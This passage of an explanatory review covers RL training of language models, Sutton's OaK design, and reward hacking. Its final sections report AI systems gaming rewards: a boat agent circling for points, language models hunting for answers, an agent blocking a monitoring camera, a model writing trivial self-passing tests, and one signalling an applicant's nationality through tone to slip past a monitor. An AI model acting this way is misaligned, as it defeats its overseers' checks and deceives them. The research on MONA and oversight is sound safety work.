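They also measured how likely the base version was to write the trained version's solutions, and found them about as likely as the solutions it most often writes itself. They conclude that reward training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no new kinds of reasoning. The probability comparison used only two problems, so the results with many attempts are stronger evidence.

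Yue and colleagues tested a language model that had learned from solutions written by a stronger model. It outperformed its base version at every number of attempts, so the base version's limits were not simply limits of its neural network.

### What would count as a new ability?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict test, in which training adds an ability only if the trained version solves a problem that the base version could not solve with any number of attempts. But as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, including every correct solution. Reward training could therefore hardly ever add an ability by this test. A useful test has to limit the number of attempts.

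When the number of attempts is limited, improving an old ability is hard to distinguish from adding a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts would most likely all fail. If training raises the probability to 0.95 per step, the model will solve the problem in 36% of attempts, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

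The number of attempts the base version gets therefore matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small language model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base version solved all 29. A test with one attempt would have made all 29 look like new abilities.

### Longer training and more careful measurement

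One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a language model for much longer. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) write in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that, according to the project's report, the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even when sampled many times.

Yang tested the ProRL language model on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any overlap with the training problems of DeepScaleR, a similar language model. ProRL solved more problems than its base version when both had few attempts, but the base version overtook it somewhere between the 12th and the 63rd attempt. This result is compatible with the project's claim, since a language model can start solving some problems and stop solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens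 of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems individually and found that some the base version had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. When training used only the hardest group of problems, success with 256 attempts rose above the base version's on difficult tests.

Yang also found that much of the evidence for overtaking is weaker than it looks. He tested nine publicly available trained language models with the usual limits on answer length, and only one narrowly met his standard for a real crossover. After he corrected for having run several tests, none did. Small samples partly explain this weakness. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), success with 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after reward training, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

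The limit on answer length can also affect whether the base version overtakes the trained one. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base version of DeepScaleR hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and it never overtook the trained version within 64 attempts. It did when the limit was four times as long, because it could finish more of its solutions. Model size may matter too, since Yang found clear crossovers in two language models with 1.5 billion parameters but none in two with 7 billion.

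A small minority of problems caused the real crossovers. On average, reward training improved performance on hard problems, but the trained version never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the base version could solve. On these, it nearly always finished its answer properly but kept reaching the same wrong result, often the base version's most common mistake. Even when given the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, it still failed on most of them.

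The training formula suggests how a language model can lose a correct solution that it rarely finds. When the model rarely solves a problem, all the attempts in a group usually fail, so the problem has no influence on training. Updates from other problems still change the same parameters, and a habit that earns rewards on those problems can make the rare solution even less likely. In Yang's training runs, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base version at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead of the base version throughout.

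Narrowing does not always happen. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a language model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of reward training. Its success rate on school-level problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They still conclude that training mostly sharpened existing abilities, partly because simple classifiers could detect mistakes in the model's reasoning about equally well at every stage.

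### New strategies built from known steps

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the language model had seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues made up rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, and trained a small model from scratch on chains of single replacements. During reward training, the model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter. Its only reward was 1 for reaching the target with correctly formatted steps. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying the rules one at a time.

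Before reward training, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it reliably solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts by combining several replacements into one. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The network learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly. It first became better at single replacements, then began to find shortcuts like this one, and by the end was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

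With a simpler method, imitating its own successful attempts, the network improved faster at first but then levelled off. It picked up many invalid shortcuts, because imitation copies everything in a successful attempt. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Imitation makes the shortcut more likely. Under GRPO, the advantages calculated earlier give the shortcut a total of 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, which makes it less likely.

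Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before reward training, the model rarely produced certain valid short solutions even in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it found them within 16. It could also apply the shortcuts to new variables and to a kind of problem that had never required them in training. Both tasks were hard mainly because the full solution was too long, so they favour a method that learns to compress steps. The results still show that rewarding only the final answer can turn familiar steps into a strategy that the base model practically never uses.

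Other 2026 results suggest the same thing but are less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) reports that a language model trained to search for information did better with its best of two attempts than the base version did with its best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the base version would have caught up with more, as Yue and colleagues' base versions often did. *PRISM* (2026) reports steady improvement on programming problems that a language model had always failed at the start of reward training.

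The training objective also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared a new objective with GRPO, starting from the same base model. The model trained with the new objective solved every problem that either the base model or the GRPO-trained model could solve, and three more. So some of the narrowing comes from particular algorithms and may not be a general consequence of maximising a reward.

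These studies suggest that reward training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, but can also build new strategies when the base model already has their parts and succeeds often enough to start learning. This training still saves a great deal of computation. For a user who cannot check the answers, a first attempt that is usually right is much more useful than a hundred attempts that include a correct one.

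### Solving open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they could not have copied the solutions from their training text. Reward training may have helped, but so may larger networks, more text and more computation for each problem. To measure the effect of reward training, researchers would have to give the same problems and the same number of attempts to a base version that had not yet received it.

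The number of attempts is especially important for formal proofs, because a computer can check them. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the checker can find it, and the problem is solved. A wide range of attempts can then be more useful than a high success rate on the first one, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found would be a loss.

### Do these language models have goals?

Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, said in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models have none. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was their goal. Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so nothing to test knowledge against.

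This is a fair description of learning to predict text. The text already exists, so the language model's predictions do not change what comes next. In that respect, the language model resembles the corridor robot with a perfect model but no reward.

Reward training is different, because the language model's own tokens determine whether it gets the reward, and training changes its policy to earn more reward. The checker is outside the model's control, as Sutton and Barto require of a reward. When Patel mentioned mathematics competitions, Sutton accepted that a language model can be given the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to ordinary planning, because an agent can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas in the physical world it has to learn them.

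Jin Yezi's *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning", 2026) reports that he repeated the criticism in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that language models trained mainly on human data are limited because they lack goals and rewards. In another speech that year, he described discovery as a process of producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he thinks ordinary generative AI cannot do this because it does not evaluate its results. He did count AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model, as capable of true discovery.

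GRPO closely fits Sutton's description of discovery. The 16 attempts are the variations, the checker evaluates them, and the update keeps what worked. His claim that language models lack goals therefore holds for models trained only to predict text, but not for those also trained with a reward.

An agent can still pursue a goal after training ends and rewards stop arriving. AlphaZero's weights do not change during a match, yet it plays to win. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton emphasised that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. Fixed weights stop an agent from learning but do not remove its goal. Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK, is meant to let agents keep learning. Javed, his co-founder, said in the same interview that he has no objection to training on text first, as long as learning continues afterwards.

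Sutton is more convincing when he says that mathematics is a special case. Checkable rewards cover only tasks where a program can test for success, and most of what people ask of language models is not like that. KARL extends the method a little, because its searches determine what it reads next, so it has to learn some consequences of its actions from experience. Even where a checker exists, training instils the goal of passing the check, and some language models learn to do that without doing the task.

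## OaK, a proposal for planning in a world too large to model

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to, in a world too complicated for it to model completely. So far it consists of a plan and a few small experiments.

### The big world hypothesis

The design rests on the *big world hypothesis*, which Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed published in 2024. Its central claim, quoted in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In an earlier talk, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed concluded that such an agent cannot represent the best policy or the correct value function, even with infinite data.

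The rules of chess are a complete model that fits easily into any computer, so exhaustive planning in chess is slow but possible in principle. In a big world, the agent has no complete model to search. Suppose a robot has 20 bits of memory and has to keep track of which of 21 tiles are dirty. Its memory can be in 2²⁰ states, but there are 2²¹ patterns of dirt, so there must be at least two patterns that it cannot tell apart, however long it plans. One more bit would be enough for the tiles, but no amount of memory would let the robot store the whole world, because the robot and its memory are part of that world. Other agents make the world even harder to model. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, since each is as complex as the other.

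An agent can know the rules of its world perfectly and still lack the memory to predict it far ahead. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are part of the world's own computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict one cell a single step ahead, an agent needs to know 9 cells. For two steps it needs 25, and for 100 steps 201², or 40,401. An agent made of a limited number of cells soon runs out of room to store them. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited memory and stands outside the worlds it considers.

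An agent's model of a big world leaves things out. If the agent searched every future the model allows, it would find the best plan for a simplified world, and a faster computer would only find the same plan sooner.

The hypothesis also implies that the agent should keep learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that has to choose what to take in, keep and discard. If a robot can store a map of only one floor, it should replace the map when it moves to another floor, even though neither floor has changed.

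Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that maximise *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Such an agent does worse if it stops learning. This is partly true by definition, because their practical measure compares the agent's prediction errors with and without further learning, and the difference is zero once learning stops. The proof does not cover agents with an ordinary reward, and some of these, such as a robot that never leaves its corridor, might lose nothing by keeping a fixed policy.

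People can also update an agent's model. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer mentioned that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulators' mistakes. He wants agents to learn their own simulators so they can correct the mistakes from experience.

### Options and their models

Small errors in a learned model add up when an agent uses it to look many steps ahead, and the later states it predicts may not even be possible. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, 2022) notes that planning with learned models often works worse than learning without a model, despite using much more memory and computation. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time gets 40 steps in a row right only 45% of the time. Three longer predictions covering the same 40 steps, each right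 95% of the time, would all be right 86% of the time.

OaK makes these longer predictions with *options*. An option is a policy and a rule for when to stop. For example, the option "go to the lift" specifies which way the robot moves from each tile and stops at the lift door. A single move is an option that always stops after one step.

The model of an option predicts how much reward the agent will collect on the way and where it will end up. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s and stops after K steps. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the two parts of the model as:

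r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1)R_K]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(the option stops in s′ after exactly k steps)

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The second formula takes the probability of stopping in s′ after each possible number of steps, discounts it for the delay, and adds up the results. If the robot always reaches the lift in 12 steps and γ is 0.99, then p for the lift door is 0.99¹², or 0.886. The missing 0.114 is the discount for the time taken. Because the discount is already in p, the agent can use options and single moves in the same update:

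v(s) ← maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)v(s′)]

Suppose the robot is at a desk upstairs, and reaching a charger on the ground floor earns 10. It has three options: going to the lift, riding down, and going from the lift to the charger. Working backwards from the charger gives:

| Starting point | Best option | Steps | r | p for the next starting point | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, ground floor | Go to the charger | 20 | 8.26 | none, the run ends | 8.26 |
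| Lift, upstairs | Ride down | 8 | 0 | 0.923 | 0.923 × 8.26 = 7.62 |
| Desk | Go to the lift | 12 | 0 | 0.886 | 0.886 × 7.62 = 6.76 |

The desk's value is 10 × 0.99³⁹ = 6.76, the same as if the robot had planned all 40 steps one by one. With four possible moves at each step, an exhaustive planner would have to consider 4⁴⁰ sequences, more than 10²⁴, while three choices among three options give only 27. A table of values for single moves would also avoid this search, but it would need at least 40 updates to carry the charger's reward back to the desk, compared with three when planning with options.

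These savings come after the robot has learned the options and their models, which may take a lot of experience. The robot could also miss a better route that none of its options follows. It can guard against this by also considering single moves, but each update then requires more evaluations.

### How OaK makes its own options

In the example, a person chose the three options. An agent in a big world would have to find its own, because its designers cannot know in advance which ones will be useful. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps by which Sutton wants an agent to do this:

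1. *Construct a feature.* The robot combines signals from its sensors into a number that is high when it is at a lift door.
2. *Pose a subproblem.* It sets itself the task of making that number high.
3. *Learn an option.* By trial and error, it learns how to reach a lift door and when to stop.
4. *Learn the option's model.* It learns how long the trip takes, what reward it collects on the way and where it ends up.
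5. *Plan with the model.* It treats "go to the lift" as a single step when it works out how to reach the charger.

The results of planning then affect which features the agent keeps. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) proposes that the agent continually check how useful each feature, subproblem, option and model is. If the model of "go to the lift" never helps with planning, the agent should delete it, along with the option and the subproblem, and try a different feature. A small agent could in this way use its limited memory for the part of the world it is in. New features can build on old ones, so the agent's plans can become more abstract over time.

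OaK also lets the agent combine options, like notes in a chord. Ten options that can each be on or off give 1,023 combinations with at least one on, although the agent would still have to learn models of the combinations it uses.

The agent does all this learning and planning while it acts. Its policy has to choose an action at every step, and planning continues in the background when there is time. If a plan isn't ready, the policy can choose an action that commits the agent to little, as a chess player may hold off on a risky move until she is sure of it.

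In a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, Sutton compared the cycle to a baby playing with toys. He showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, and described the baby as setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). He regards this kind of play as a central part of intelligence.

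### Keeping self-set goals tied to the main reward

An agent that sets its own goals may spend its time on useless ones, or learn to reach useful places in costly ways. If the robot's only aim is to reach the lift quickly, it may learn to drive through wet paint. Sutton, Machado and colleagues therefore propose *reward-respecting subtasks*, in which the ordinary reward still counts on the way. The agent looks for the option that maximises:

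E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1)R_K + γ^(K−1)z(S_K)]

Here z(S_K) is a *stopping value*, which depends on the state where the option stops. For the subtask of making feature i high, it is:

z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The first term, v̂(s), is the agent's current estimate of the state's value on the main task. The agent calculates it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In the second term, xᵢ(s) is the level of feature i, wᵢ is its current weight, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. This term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. Without it, the subtask would be much the same as the main task and probably teach the agent nothing new.

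Being at the lift is valuable when the working charger is on another floor and worth little when the charger is on the robot's own floor. The bonus lets the robot learn the way to the lift before it needs to go there. If a feature's weight never changed, the agent could learn that weight once and would have no reason to prepare an option for the feature.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 72 cells divided into two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent started in one room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the doorway was an area where every step that ended there gave a reward of -1. The best route went round this area and took 18 steps. An option designed only to take the shortest path to the doorway went through the area, while the reward-respecting option went round it.

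With accurate models, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single moves alone. Adding the shortest-path option made it slower, because each update had one more possibility to evaluate and that option was rarely part of a good route.

The size of the bonus matters. Suppose the way round to the doorway takes 12 steps, and a shortcut takes 8, with the third, fourth and fifth costing 1 each. If the stopping value at the doorway equals the bonus weight w̄ᵢ, the two routes are worth:

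| Bonus weight | Way round | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 |
| 100 | 89.5 | 90.3 |

With a weight of 100, getting the bonus four steps sooner outweighs the penalties. In the experiment, the option likewise took the longer way round with a weight of 1 and the shortest path with a weight of 100, and its behaviour with a weight of 10 was in between. A self-set goal is therefore compatible with the main reward only if its bonus is in proportion to that reward. Basing the bonus on weights that the feature has had should help, but an agent that once badly overestimated a feature could still give it too large a bonus.

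In a second experiment, set in four rooms, the agent moved in its chosen direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning was faster with reward-respecting options for the four doorways than with options from three other methods. Planning with single moves alone started more slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value for the starting position. Sutton and colleagues caution that this lead may not mean much, because some estimates were higher than the true value could be. The options made planning faster but did not clearly lead to a better final plan.

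These comparisons leave out the time the agent needs to learn its models. In the two-room grid, it wandered at random for 50,000 steps, though about 20,000 would have been enough for near-optimal planning. This preparation is worthwhile if the agent lives a long time and often has to plan again in surroundings that stay partly the same. The researchers also chose the doorways themselves, so the experiments did not test whether an agent can find useful features. They ran the steps of the cycle one after another, whereas OaK would run them all at once.

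### What OaK still lacks

Sutton said in the May lecture that he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because it needs reliable continual learning, which nobody has achieved. A neural network that learns from a continuous stream of experience can forget what it knew and gradually lose its ability to learn. Either failure would be especially harmful in OaK, because its parts depend on each other. If the lift-door feature changes, the option that relies on it may stop working, and the option's model may then be wrong.

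He proposes two remedies. The first is to give every weight in the network its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. Most weights would then change very little with each new example, which would protect old knowledge. Ordinary training starts with random weights but gradually loses their variety, so the second remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps adding new units with random weights during training.

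Lewandowski and colleagues found that continual learning can be hard even without an outside world. Their agent saw only its own actions, and had to keep finding behaviour that it could not yet predict but could learn to predict. Ordinary deep networks failed to keep this up, while deep linear networks succeeded and did better with more layers. However, linear networks can represent only straight-line relationships between inputs and outputs, which is far too limited for most tasks.

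In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the game developer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's announcement that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the lab's long-term aim is an agent that runs on 20 watts. A human brain uses about the same amount of power.

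Javed told Sequoia Capital that a network with a trillion weights could not run on 20 watts today, since storing the weights alone would probably take more than that. Sutton estimated that ten years of hardware progress would make computing about 100 times more efficient, so the goal is plausible if such a network could run on 2,000 watts now. Javed thought this was possible with the right algorithms, but neither pointed to a system that does it. Sutton also said he hoped to have much better continual deep learning in the next couple of years, but he spoke of building the full architecture as future work.

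### Should researchers design this structure?

Designing a cycle of features, subproblems and options may be unnecessary, since a large network might develop something similar if doing so earned more reward. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without anyone programming it to. Sutton's own essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) also seems to support this objection. It argues that systems with built-in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation.

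Sutton replies that the essay is about knowledge of a particular subject, such as rules for finding edges in images. OaK would contain no such knowledge. Its designers would specify how an agent creates and tests abstractions, but the agent would have to discover which ones suit its world. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that general methods can still need sophisticated algorithms, and said at MIT that the core of such an agent might fit in about five pages of code.

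He also argues that ordinary training is a slow way to find new abstractions, because it changes a network only in directions that already help. An agent should instead try out new features before it knows whether they are useful. If the world is always bigger than the agent, the agent will need new abstractions even after training ends. A network that could no longer change would be limited to the abstractions it learned in training, even if those were good.

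The four-room experiment gives Sutton some support. One of the other methods, *option-critic*, starts with random options and gradually adjusts them to earn more of the main reward, without setting any subtasks. Planning was slowest with its options, partly because of how the researchers tested them. Option-critic had learned nearly optimal routes to the goal, but its options were poor in places it rarely visited, and the planner updated states at random. A planner that focused on relevant states, as on the racetrack, might have made better use of them. But option-critic also rarely produced four distinct, useful options, because it had no bonuses to give them different places to stop. This is better evidence for setting explicit subtasks than the slow planning is.

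Sutton weakened his case in the Sequoia Capital interview by saying that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it, which MuZero did in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. MuZero does learn its own internal description of each state, but its model predicts the effect of one action at a time, so it cannot treat a longer behaviour such as "go to the lift" as a single step.

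To settle the question, researchers could put an OaK agent and an ordinary network in the same changing world, with the same amount of computation, and see which earned more reward. They would first need a version of OaK that can keep learning.

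## A boat race, and what happens when the reward is wrong

An agent that earns more reward is better only if the reward measures what its designers want. Often the reward measures something that is easier to count and usually correlates with what they want. Researchers call such a reward a *proxy reward*. They call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would object to.

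### The boat that never finished

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

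A small calculation shows when circling pays. Suppose the course takes 20 steps, a racing boat collects 2 points on each step, and the game ends at the finish. A circling boat collects only 1 point per step but can go on for ever. The returns are:

racing: 2(1 − γ²⁰) / (1 − γ)

circling: 1 / (1 − γ)

Racing is better if γ²⁰ is less than a half, which means a discount rate below about 0.966.

| Discount rate, γ | Racing | Circling | Bonus for finishing that would make them equal |
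|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 10 | None needed |
| 0.99 | 36.4 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.999 | 39.6 | 1,000 | 979 |

A designer who tested this reward with γ at 0.9 would see the boat racing properly and might think the reward was right. But with γ at 0.99, the boat goes to the lagoon. A bonus for finishing helps only if it is large enough for the discount rate in use. Without discounting, circling earns more than finishing if the game's time limit is more than 40 steps.

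DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as the marathon runner's shaping reward did. The same remedy would work here, because if the boat gained points for moving toward the finish and lost them for moving away, the gains and losses would cancel out over a full circle. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players or having people rate its runs, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

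### Language models that go looking for the answer

When developers train language models on answers that a program can check, passing the check is a proxy for doing the task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading language models difficult programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly all the models still looked for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments where the answer could be found.

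Rewarding only the final answer makes such habits worthwhile. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that under such a reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, it earns 0.05 on average, while admitting failure earns nothing. The paper conjectures that this is why language models take such shortcuts on science problems, but nobody has yet tested the idea on those problems by changing the training.

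An agent can also go in circles without getting more reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play a text version of a boat race on a small grid, without telling them the aim. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile that gave points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini's average score was 9.43, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so its loop looks more like poor planning than a clever trick.

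They also trained smaller language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on grids of this kind. The visible reward went up, but a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted did not improve and sometimes fell. The models could already earn some reward at the start, and they settled on whatever earned it before discovering the safer strategies.

### How a longer horizon can make things worse

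Better planning would have helped GPT-5-mini, but it can also make a reward hack possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues studied this in *MONA* (2025), using a 4 × 4 grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

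Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 15. Their returns are 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. An agent with a horizon of 5 steps finds no reward. With a horizon of 10 it finds the intended solution, and with a horizon of 20 it finds both and chooses the trick. The reward is wrong in all three cases, but the agent with a horizon of 10 behaves well because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to find the trick. In the experiments, too, lengthening the horizon made the agent better at the task at first, and then more likely to block the camera.

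This is only a tendency. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. If the reward is right, as in chess, looking further ahead usually only helps.

Long plans are also harder for people to check. Early steps can interfere with how people judge later ones, as blocking the camera does. A good plan may also look wrong. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is correct, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is a proxy, a strange plan that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and a person who doesn't understand the plan can't tell which.

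### MONA, or planning one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent optimises only one step at a time, and an overseer judges what each step is worth in the long run. Its policy is:

π(s) = arg maxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a run also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. Under MONA it doesn't, so the reward from a later hack doesn't strengthen the actions that set it up.

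The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the overseer's approval in place of the value of the next state. If the approval equals the correct value of what follows, the agent's policy is optimal. If it equals the value of acting as an expert would from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can still pursue long-term aims, but the overseer has to supply the foresight that AlphaZero gets from its value network and search.

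Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on the tests it had written but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could influence how the language model wrote them.

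In the second setting, a language model summarised each loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. The designers did not want nationality to count, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

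The ordinary version did better than that. Its summaries left out nationality but described the same finances in a more doubtful tone if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and it then based its decision on the tone. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions.

The monitor may not have taught the ordinary version to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the language model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think it probably tended to avoid the subject even before training.

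The third setting was the grid with the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from the data that the original researchers released for agents with neural networks:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This doesn't matter if the extra reward comes from hacking. But the method also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a blunder would not have approved it, and the agent would have had no later reward to learn from. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because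 people could still detect and correct most of their hacks. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

Whether MONA works depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed language model make the decision from each summary, and based the approval on that decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries that swayed the model, and nationality affected the outcome again. An overseer who bases approval on how things turned out brings back the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove.

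An overseer who relies on foresight alone may not give enough guidance. The ideal approval in the camera grid came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, which a designer with a new problem won't have. Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might raise that rate considerably.

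MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that only listed the expected answer to each test. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and these may need to be very small for a very capable agent.

### Does an agent want its reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained to maximise reward does not necessarily want reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At the moment of reward the robot is occupied with rubbish and bins, so training strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish when it sees some. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no tendency to press it. If it has come to care about tidying,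 it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only bin is in a blue room, training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that tidy up and robots that seek blue walls. He adds that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people mainly want other things.

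Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward. If there were a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, for instance, value iteration would pass its value back through the states leading to it, until the agent set off to get it. Turner answers that such proofs assume the agent tries everything, which no real-world agent could survive.

He later limited the essay to agents that have no model and adjust their policies directly, including language models trained with GRPO. He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser. The corridor robot is also one when it plans with its table, but it would not be if it had only learned the habit of going to the fast charger.

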